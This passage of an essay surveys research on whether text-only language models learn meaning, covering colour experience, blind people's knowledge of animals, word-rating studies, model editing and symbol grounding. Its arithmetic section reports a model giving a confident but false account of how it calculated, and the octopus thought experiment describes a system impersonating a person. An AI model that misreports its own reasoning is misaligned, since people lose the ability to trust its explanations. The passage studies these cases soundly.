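The most general proof by Merrill's group covers only differences in meaning that change what somebody is likely to write. Some differences in sensory experience might not affect what people write. Suppose Ana has always seen ripe bananas the way Ben sees grass. Both learned the word "yellow" from adults who pointed at bananas and lemons, so both call bananas yellow, and their writing may never reveal the difference in what they see. The philosopher John Locke described a case like this in the seventeenth century.

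Ana and Ben could still share a great deal of knowledge about colour. They know the same facts, such as that bananas are yellow and turn brown. They also know the structure of colour, meaning how colours relate to one another, such as that orange lies between red and yellow and that pink is closer to red than to green. Taste also has facts, such as that lemons are sour, and structure, such as that a grapefruit tastes more like a lemon than like honey. But Ana and Ben do not share the experience of seeing yellow. The third premise, that a model can recover from text the knowledge that language carries, might therefore hold for facts and structure but fail for experience.

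### Mary and the tomato

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She studies colour vision from black-and-white books and television, and learns every physical fact about it, from the wavelengths of light to what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato and say "red". Then she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she then learns something new, which is what it is like to see red.

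Before Mary left the room, she could have answered any question about the colours of fruit and arranged the colour names in order around a circle. If she still learned something from seeing the tomato, then perfect scores on tests of facts and structure would not have shown that she knew what red was like. The same goes for language models, because researchers test them on facts and structure.

Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. He later gave up this view, but the point about tests doesn't depend on it. The philosopher Laurence Nemirow, for example, replied that Mary gains the ability to recognise red by sight and to imagine it, but learns no new facts. Even on his account, her books hadn't given her this know-how.

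Daniel Dennett rejected the story in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). In his version, someone shows Mary a bright blue banana and she spots the trick at once, because a person who knew everything physical about colour vision would know in advance how blue and yellow things would affect her. If Dennett is right, someone with complete knowledge of the physical facts would have nothing left to learn from seeing colour. But no corpus contains Mary's complete science, so his argument gives little reason to think that a model that knows the colour of bananas also knows the rest of what Mary knows.

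Mary is also much better equipped than a text-only model. She has normal eyes, has seen shades of grey, and has presumably eaten tomatoes. People born blind are a closer comparison for colour, although they too can touch and taste tomatoes.

### Does a hippopotamus have fur?

Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who had heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat it correctly but think that "yellow" meant the way a marigold feels. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what twenty people born blind knew about how animals look. They and twenty sighted people sorted cards naming thirty animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

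The researchers compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using an index that rises when people need few words and choose the same ones.

| Quality | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

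Blind participants did worst on colour, although it is the easiest feature to describe and they should have done best on it if they mainly remembered what sighted people had told them. Sighted participants consistently made piles of white animals, grey animals and so on, but no such groups appeared in the blind participants' sorting.

The blind participants' other mistakes suggest how they had worked out their answers. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, whereas nearly all the sighted participants said that both have skin. Most land mammals have fur, so this is a good guess for someone who knows only that a hippo is a land mammal. Blind participants were no more likely than sighted ones to say that a bird had fur. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of the sighted group picked the parrot, but 63% of the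 blind group picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Blind participants were also more likely to say that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, and they were right, although the scales are too fine to see easily.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is.

### Feathers on a goldfish

A blind person still has to learn from other people that a hippo is a land mammal, and language might teach them more than that. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan examined word vectors from programs that learn only by predicting which words occur near each other. The distances between animals' names partly matched how people sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour. The vectors also separated animals with skin, scales, fur and feathers well above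 chance, and reflected the family relationships from which Kim's participants had supposedly inferred the animals' other features. The vectors captured colour much less well than shape, as did blind people's answers.

Kim, Elli and Bedny replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the vectors on every quality. The vectors also led to errors that people never make, such as giving a goldfish feathers. The researchers suggested that a model would do better if it could make inferences, such as concluding from lions having fur that bears do too. The programs were far simpler than a large language model, so their errors are better evidence about how blind people learn than about the limits of text.

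The weak results for colour are puzzling, because colours are easy to name. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) gives a likely reason, based on 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the thirty animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. Speakers mentioned white elephants more often than grey ones, for instance, which is another example of reporting bias. Only a quarter of all mentions of an animal's colour gave the typical colour, so a blind listener who remembered every description would often be wrong about which colour was typical.

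This weakens the argument against learning from descriptions, since blind people may have remembered descriptions that misled them. Ostarek and colleagues think that remembering and inferring depend on each other, which seems right. A blind person can infer that an ostrich has feathers because it is a bird, but probably learned that it is a bird from other people's talk. Being a bear doesn't imply being white, so a blind person has to learn that polar bears are white from someone who mentions it.

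### Two bananas and two cars

Isolated facts of this sort are only part of understanding colour. People can also work out whether two things of the same kind are likely to be the same colour, which Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Blind and sighted people agreed that two bananas or two stop signs probably match, while two cars may well not. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), a US government research body, blind participants also understood why. A stop sign has to be easy to recognise, but a car works equally well in any colour. Barratt, who summarised the study for the British Psychological Society, reports that blind participants made similar inferences about new objects when they knew only the objects' category.

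Blind people can therefore know why things have their colours without knowing what some of those colours are. They may also know a thing's colour but make little use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

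In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of sixty man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and many colours would be useful for only one object in each pair. All three gave higher estimates for that object. The estimates of individual blind participants had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual participants, whether blind or sighted.

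The researchers then measured how many more colours each respondent gave to one member of a pair than to the other. GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23). This would be expected if GPT-4 and blind people rely on language while sighted people partly remember what they have seen. But blind and sighted people also agreed with each other (0.51), so the results do not simply separate sighted people from those who rely on language.

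One blind participant reasoned that a manual would need a single colour to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 explained its answer as a sighted person would, with "Most I've seen usually have a base color". A system that learns from sighted people's writing will produce such phrases whether or not it has seen anything, so its remarks about its own experience are poor evidence that it has experience.

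Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, treat GPT-4 as also trained on images. OpenAI presented GPT-4 as accepting images, so the version in the colour study may have been trained on images even if it accepted only text from users. If so, its results cannot show what language alone contains.

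### The order of the colours

Knowing that bananas are yellow does not tell someone how yellow relates to other colours. Blind adults know these relations fairly well. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which blind participants judged orange and red to be similar to each other and different from blue and green. Blind people also share many of sighted people's colour associations. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) mentions the links between red and heat and between blue and cold, which sighted people may learn partly from seeing glowing embers. Blind people cannot touch or hear orange, so they must have learned most of this from language.

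Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, looked for the same kind of structure in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models to judge how similar two colours, sounds or tastes were, and compared the answers with judgements from people who had perceived those stimuli. The models' judgements had a statistically significant correlation with people's in all six modalities, four of which belong to hearing (pitch, loudness, consonants and timbre).

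They also reproduced two well-known patterns. One was the colour wheel, in which violet is next to red although the two are at opposite ends of the rainbow. The other was the pitch spiral. A note of 880 hertz sounds in one way more like a note of 440 hertz, an octave below, than like its neighbours on the keyboard. Marjieh and colleagues regard such results as a lower bound on how much information language contains about perception, since a better model might extract more.

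However, the bound may not come from ordinary language. A model that takes only words needs a written substitute for a colour, and one the researchers used was the hex code, which programmers use to specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. In the usual codes for red, orange and yellow, red stays at 255 while green goes from 0 to 165 to 255, so anyone who can read the numbers can see that orange is in the middle. Engineers chose these three lights to suit the colour receptors in human eyes, so the code contains some of the structure of human vision. Musical writing helps in a similar way, because 440 and 880 hertz are both written as A.

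Colour words provide a better test. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared the positions of colour terms inside BERT and other text-only models with a standard map of how similar the colours look to people. The two agreed significantly, though not closely enough for one to replace the other. The way people write about colours therefore reflects at least some of the structure of colour, and a model can learn it without pictures.

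### How much do you smell a flower?

Xu and colleagues tested a much wider range of words than colour terms. They used two collections of ratings in which thousands of people had scored words on numerical scales, and asked four models to rate about 4,400 of the same words under the same instructions. Seven of the scales did not directly concern the body, such as how exciting a word is. Six measured experience through the senses, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it, and five measured experience through movement, such as how much a person experiences it through actions of the torso.

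People disagree about such questions, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Trained on images | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
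| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Google made PaLM and Gemini. GPT-3.5 learned from text, but OpenAI also tuned it with human ratings of its answers, so it is not a pure case of learning from a corpus.

A second analysis compared whole patterns of similarity between words, such as whether pasta is closer to noodles than to roses. The two OpenAI models agreed with people only slightly less on the senses than on the other scales (0.13 standard deviations), but much less on movement (1.87). Google's models agreed with people much less on both, with no reliable difference between the senses and movement. The finding that movement is hardest to learn from text therefore depends partly on which company's models are tested.

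The models that had trained on images agreed with people better on scales related to vision, touch and how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The images may have helped, but GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5 in rating movement and excitement, so some of its advantage probably came from being a better model in general. Gemini, which had trained on images, still fell short of human agreement on every sensory scale. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings were more like people's than those of GPT-4o, a later system built by OpenAI to handle images and sound as well as text.

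A low score might also mean that a model has the information but uses the scale differently from people. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave extra training to GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Before this training, its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had almost no correlation with human ratings (−0.08). A lack of pictures can't explain this, because the model accepts images. After it trained on English speakers' ratings, the correlation between its overall pattern of word similarities and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

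Training only on Dutch sensory ratings also raised agreement about movement in English, from 0.105 to 0.345. The model could not have learned from those ratings which English words involve the legs or hands. Training on similar information written as questions and answers helped very little. These results suggest that training on the ratings mainly helped GPT-4o-mini express something it had already learned, though it also added some information from people with bodies. Taste improved less than most scales, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the ratings, since people gave most words a taste score close to zero.

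Training similar models with and without pictures is a fairer test of what pictures add. Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, tested small models like BERT on the colours of 109 familiar things and on thousands of other visible features, such as the stalk of a cherry. Models trained on pictures and text did not do significantly better than text-only models trained on the captions and questions written about such pictures. That text greatly improved BERT's scores. People describing a picture mention colours and stalks that other writers take for granted. The researchers had to disconnect the image input to test the models with words, which may have put the picture-trained models at a disadvantage.

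### A sweater full of leaves

Ratings of movement measure how much a word has to do with the body, but not what a body could do with a particular thing. The psychologist James Gibson called the uses an object offers a body its affordances. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to a lion, and a person can also use it to reach a high shelf or wedge a door shut. Nobody could list all of a chair's affordances, but people recognise new ones without effort.

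In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson (2000) tested whether word statistics could account for this ability. In one of their stories, Marissa has forgotten to bring her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with leaves. In another version, she fills it with water. People find the leaves sensible and the water absurd, although hardly any of them have tried either. Glenberg and Robertson compared these judgements with the results of latent semantic analysis, an early method of computing word vectors from text, which rated the two versions about equally related to the rest of the story. They argued that readers understand the sentence by imagining the action, and notice the problem with the water when they imagine resting their head on the sweater.

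Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer language models in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (2022). Only GPT-3, a text-only model, distinguished uses that would work from uses that wouldn't. People judged sentences about workable uses to be more sensible, and GPT-3's probabilities accounted for about a third of that effect. Jones and colleagues concluded that people use something beyond the statistics of language.

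People may well do so, but GPT-3's partial success is evidence that text also contains some information about new uses of things. A reader can reject the water by reasoning that wool leaks and that a pillow should be soft and dry, all of which writers mention. The missing two thirds might be due to GPT-3's lack of a body, or only to its weakness at combining such facts. Much stronger systems have replaced GPT-3 since 2020, but they have generally learned from more than text, so their scores could not settle the question.

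### Neighbours in words and pictures

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that language models and image models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because text and pictures both record the same world. They compare this shared model to Plato's realm of ideal forms. As evidence, they observe that as the two kinds of model get larger, they measure the distance between things in increasingly similar ways. If they are right, text-only models learn much of the structure that other systems get from seeing.

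A model's representation of a caption or a picture is a list of numbers, and the numbers in one model don't correspond to those in another. The researchers therefore compare neighbours. They take a collection of pictures with captions, give the captions to a language model and the pictures to an image model, and find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

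m = (1/n) Σ |T(i) ∩ V(i)| / k

Here n is the number of pairs, T(i) is the set of items whose captions are closest to caption i in the language model, and V(i) is the set of items whose pictures are closest to picture i in the image model. If k is 10 and three of the ten captions nearest to caption i belong to pictures that are also among the ten nearest to picture i, item i scores 0.3.

If the two models' neighbours always matched, the score would be 1. Huh and colleagues reported scores of at most about 0.16 between language and image models. With ten neighbours and about a thousand pairs, chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common. But most of the neighbours differ, and a rising score may level off far below 1.

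Researchers have since questioned whether the rise is real. Larger models usually represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which leaves more room for accidental matches. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites this problem in its account of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), and suggests that part of the reported alignment may be due to chance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that more capable models are more alike when researchers count shared nearest neighbours, but that other measures of similarity do not show this trend.

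Researchers also disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging on. Huh and colleagues describe an ideal model in which the closeness of two events equals their PMI, the measure of co-occurrence described earlier. These are events in the world, but a text-only model learns from words, which can co-occur differently. Photographs of elephants mostly show grey ones, for example, while film subtitles more often describe elephants as white. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different sources line up but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

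Even perfect agreement about neighbours would show only shared structure. Ana and Ben would both put yellow between orange and green and still see it differently. Agreement also wouldn't settle what either model represents. Suppose part of a model responds to horses and also, on dark nights, to cows. It might represent horses and sometimes respond by mistake, or it might represent anything that is a horse or a cow in the dark. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that measures based on correlation can't solve it. The paper suggests looking at what a representation does in a task. For example, if a model represents yellow, researchers could alter that representation and see whether the model's judgments about which bananas are ripe change.

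## Whether what a model extracts is knowledge

Changing part of a model and watching which answers change is also one of the best ways to test the argument's fourth premise, that what a model recovers from text is knowledge. Correct answers alone can't establish this. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose builders had stored a sensible reply to everything a judge could type. It would pass any test of conversation, but few philosophers would call it intelligent, because it only looks up its replies. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner say we should rule out that a language model works like this machine, known as Blockhead, before we credit the model with anything more. Large networks can memorise a great deal, including labels that researchers assigned at random to millions of examples. But Millière and Buckner think language models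 do more than memorise, because the models combine patterns from their training into new text.

A model that works nothing like Blockhead could still fall short of knowledge, because its word "milk" might not be about milk, or about anything else. These problems are separate, so evidence that a model avoids one does not show that it avoids the other.

### One cause behind many answers

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a standard for saying that a system tacitly knows a rule. The standard lies between two extremes. At one extreme is a system like Cyc, which had its rules written down and retrieved a rule before applying it. At the other is a system that merely behaves as if it followed a rule. For example, the answers of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine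 had raised this problem against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. If several sets of rules describe what people say, their speech alone can't show which set guides them.

Davies's solution was to look at what causes the behaviour. He set three constraints:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
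- **Causal systematicity:** where several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism inside the system produces them all.
- **Syntactic structure:** inputs that are alike in meaning share a physical property, and this property sets the mechanism going. (Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.)

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates the difference this makes with prompts about tourist attractions. Suppose two networks both complete three sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The first has a separate route to the answer for each sentence, while in the second all three routes pass through one mechanism. The networks behave identically until a researcher interferes with them. Changing one route in the first network alters only one answer, but changing the shared mechanism in the second alters all three,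 while sentences about the Brandenburg Gate still end in "Berlin". By Davies's standard, only the second network tacitly knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not meet the third constraint. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" may produce a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees that they will trigger the same mechanism, and causal systematicity fails as well. Oddly, this puts such a network in the same class as Blockhead, even if, unlike Blockhead, it handles new sentences well.

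Budding replies that the third constraint is stricter than necessary. She thinks inputs with similar meanings only need vectors that are close together, because the network can then recognise them as similar and process them similarly. She credits this to the embedding layer, the first step in a language model, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

Current language models differ somewhat from Budding's account, in ways that partly help her case. In most of them, the embedding layer gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, and later layers add the context. So "coffee" starts with the same vector in both phrases, much as Davies required. Budding's weaker constraint is still necessary for paraphrases that share no content words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark that Parisians once hated". But words can have close vectors and still differ in meaning. "Hot"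 and "cold" tend to have close vectors because they occur in similar contexts, yet a model that treated them alike would give wrong answers about temperature. Only experiments can show whether a model uses one mechanism where the meaning is the same and different ones where it is not.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence is an experiment that Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. She discusses their results for GPT-J, a text-only model that had not been tuned with human ratings. The researchers took a prompt that GPT-J completed correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They corrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the answer back. The pieces that did included the middle layers' multilayer perceptrons, which transform each token's vector separately.

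The researchers suspected that these parts work like a store of labelled facts, in which the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" acts as a key that retrieves a value holding properties such as the tower's location. To test this, they calculated a new value that would place the tower in Rome and changed the model's parameters to insert it. Although they had worked from a single sentence, the model also gave the new location in response to paraphrases, and its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. In Budding's illustration of such an edit, the tower moves to Berlin, and the model then mentions passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk there.

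Budding concludes that some language models probably have tacit knowledge, because edits produced changes that spread to paraphrases but not to other subjects, as Davies's standard predicts. She calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to spread or altered facts they should not have touched, perhaps because the same units take part in many processes. She also reports a later finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that edits work about as well in places where the tracing method had not located the fact. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the model stored the fact where researchers changed it, just as people can put out a lamp at the switch, the plug or the fuse box. Budding assesses two such methods in her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, completed later in 2025, and still describes the evidence as preliminary.

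Ordinary belief requires more than consistent answers to paraphrases. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that someone who believes a substance is poisonous can use that belief for many purposes, from protecting a child to murdering a rival. A state that only helps with one task, such as forming grammatical sentences, lacks this flexibility. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested for something similar by checking whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should also change its answer about which country a visitor has to travel to. Editing methods often failed to change such consequences. That may be a weakness of the methods more than of the models, since a clumsy edit could leave a model with two incompatible facts. Still,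 the failures make successful edits weak evidence of belief. Budding deliberately leaves open whether her kind of tacit knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense.

Her conclusion also falls short of supporting the argument about language, because countless web pages state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so GPT-J did not have to recover anything that people leave unsaid. The fact is tacit in Davies's sense because of how the network holds it. A more relevant experiment would edit an assumption that writers seldom state. Anshita Gupta and colleagues took a step in that direction in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). They found that judgements about whether everyday statements are plausible also depended on parts of GPT-2, another text-only model, that they could locate and change. The next step would be to edit the model's grasp of how quickly milk spoils and test whether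 characters in its stories still gag on old milk.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 report from the AI company Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does mental arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small chat model that was trained further after learning from text. The researchers built a more readable copy of parts of the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable. They could then follow which features influenced which others as the model answered a question.

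When the model added 36 and 59, it ran two processes in parallel. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits. It had a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They found no sign that it had used this method. Training did not require the model's explanations to match its calculations. The researchers suggest that it learned to calculate because calculating improved its predictions, and learned to explain calculations by imitating the explanations people write.

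The feature for 6 and 9 resembles the shared mechanism that Davies asked for. It was active in ordinary sums and where the addition was hidden, such as in a citation where the journal's year could be worked out from the volume number. This is better evidence of tacit knowledge in his sense than the Eiffel Tower edits, because no web page describes the model's method as a way to fill in a citation. The evidence is limited because the researchers traced a copy that only approximates the model, and they say their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

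It is less clear whether the model knows more than it can tell, as Polanyi said of people. The model can add, but it did not describe how it does so. A cyclist asked for the rule of balance will usually admit to having no idea, whereas the model gave a confident but false account. People do this too. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and practically all of them denied that position had made any difference.

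The model therefore resembles a person with tacit knowledge in one respect, because it has a skill but no access to how that skill works. Polanyi's account also requires subsidiary awareness, such as a batsman's awareness of his bat, and the study provides no evidence about whether the model is aware of anything. A simpler lesson is that a model's explanations are poor evidence of what it knows. This includes the reasons chat systems give for their advice about goats, milk or bleeding wounds, even when the advice is good.

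### A dictionary with no way out

Even if a model contains the right mechanisms for answering questions about milk, its words might have no connection with milk. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never gets to anything the symbols are about.

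Harnad thought that some words can get their meaning from other words that are already connected with the world. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by being told it is a striped horse. The people born blind in the studies of colour and animals could likewise connect many of their words with things they had touched or heard, and learn others, such as "orange", through those words. A text-only model starts with no words connected with the world in this way.

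### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this problem into an argument that no system trained only on text can learn meaning. It has four premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what speakers use it to communicate. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, and understanding an expression e is getting from e to the intent i behind it.
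2. These intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened, a bank account or an imaginary world.
3. A language model is trained only on form, which for text means strings of characters.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out how form is related to anything outside it.

A language model therefore does not learn meaning. Conventional meaning is the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same whoever uses it. Bender and Koller argue that a model does not learn this either, because conventional meaning must also connect to a world in which sentences can be true or false.

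They illustrate the argument with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and eventually learns to predict B's replies. O has never seen the islands and could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects. One day it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

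O handles the small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out. O cannot build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" stand for. But B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has nothing useful to say, which would reveal the deception if A survived.

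Bender and Koller point out that O's compliment makes sense only because A assumes that a person sent it and supplies a meaning for it. Their claim also differs from Searle's. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in it perfectly by following rules. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will eventually produce responses that reveal its lack of understanding.

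The first two premises are hard to dispute if one accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. The third holds only for text-only models before any tuning, since they define a language model as a system trained solely to predict strings. The dispute is over the fourth premise, which the story does little to support. O has heard only two castaways, who probably never discussed bears. If it had tapped a cable carrying everything people have written about bears, sticks and panic, it could have told A to back away slowly, and the advice might have worked even though O had never seen a bear.

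### What the bear test showed

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019. When told that someone was being chased by a bear and had only sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also argued that no model trained only to predict text could do simple arithmetic. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen then gave several of their prompts to GPT-3, a larger text-only model. GPT-3 got the sums right and, after some changes to the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

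The sums count against the prediction about arithmetic. The advice is harder to assess. According to the commentary, the story is about the ability to foresee what A will need and invent something from the materials at hand, and approximately recalling what a park service recommends is not that ability. It also calls the test unfair to GPT-2. A model trained on web text learns what is likely to follow a cry for help on a web page, and in an adventure story that might well be a threat. Current chat systems give much better advice, but they are not untuned text-only models, so the argument does not cover them.

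The commentary treats the story as an illustration and notes that the claim behind it is hard to test, because the claim is only that there is some test a text-only system would fail. Passing one test doesn't refute it, so it is more useful to ask which abilities a system can acquire from form.

Merrill's group proved that differences in meaning can leave recoverable traces in text, which weakens the fourth premise but doesn't refute it. O might learn from the messages that one word stands for something edible, hard and round that grows on trees, but it would understand those descriptions only through their relations to other words. It would still be unable to pick out the coconut. Whether this prevents its word from meaning "coconut" depends on what meaning requires, and philosophers have offered several answers that are more favorable to language models.

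### Meaning without pointing

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. In their view, a word doesn't need a connection to an object to have meaning. People understand "justice" without being able to point to it, and "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine could exist. If a model's internal states relate to one another much as people's concepts do, then by this account the model has captured an important part of meaning.

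This works well for abstract words and explains the structure that text-only models learn about colours, but it works less well for "milk". In people, the role of that concept includes being triggered by the sight of a carton and causing them to reach for the fridge door. A model has the part of the role that links words to other words. That part may be enough to infer that cereal uses up milk, but it would be the same if the corpus had described a different substance with the same relations to everything else.

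A second answer is that words get their reference from the community that uses them. Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who did much to develop this idea, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had learned it from speakers who could tell the difference. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. People wrote "elm" in the training corpus because of elms, or because of other people's talk of elms, and the word has this history when a model learns it. If ants happened to trace "elm" in the sand, the shape would lack that history.

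Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. Putnam could borrow the word "elm" because he belonged to the speech community and meant to use the word as others did, and it is unclear whether a model does anything equivalent. Having the right history is not enough, since a parrot's "elm" also comes from people who use the word for elms. Collins's doubts about socialisation also apply, because he denies that reading what a group has written makes anyone a member. But if models can borrow words, their lack of sensory perception does not prevent those words from referring, just as Putnam's inability to recognise an elm did not prevent his.

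However, borrowed reference would lend little support to the fourth premise. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms although he knew almost nothing about them. A system's word "milk" could therefore refer to milk even if the system did not know that milk spoils.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take a third approach in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They draw on theories that explain what an internal state is about by its function. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing that. Similarly, a state inside a model could have the function of tracking something in the world if training preserved the state because it tracked that thing. They argue that tuning with human ratings can give states such functions, because raters compare answers with how things are. On this view, pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for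 grounding.

However, training may preserve a state for another reason. Prediction rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true. *To Dissect an Octopus* cites tests by the linguist Allyson Ettinger in which BERT, a text-only model, had to complete "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Its top two choices for both were "robin" and "bird". Training on human ratings comes closer to rewarding truth, but raters often can't check an answer and may reward one that merely sounds right. The proposal is most convincing for training on tasks whose results a program can test. Under it, tuned systems qualify as grounded more readily than text-only ones, although Coelho Mollo and Millière think prediction alone might be enough in some limited cases.

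In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses does not in principle prevent a language model from thinking, though senses may help a great deal. He considers a pure thinker, which has never perceived anything but might still do mathematics and logic or reflect on its own thoughts. The idea belongs to a long tradition that includes the medieval philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created floating in the air, without sensation, and still aware that he exists.

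This is a good reply to the claim that thought is impossible without perception, but it does not show that any language model thinks. Nor would a being that could reason only about numbers and itself help A. Common sense is largely about everyday things such as bears and boxes, and thoughts about those things need some link to them, whether through the senses, other speakers or training.

### A board that nobody described

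A model that built an inner picture of the situation its text describes would have more than relations between words. Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues looked for such a picture in 2023 using Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player turns over a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own discs. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

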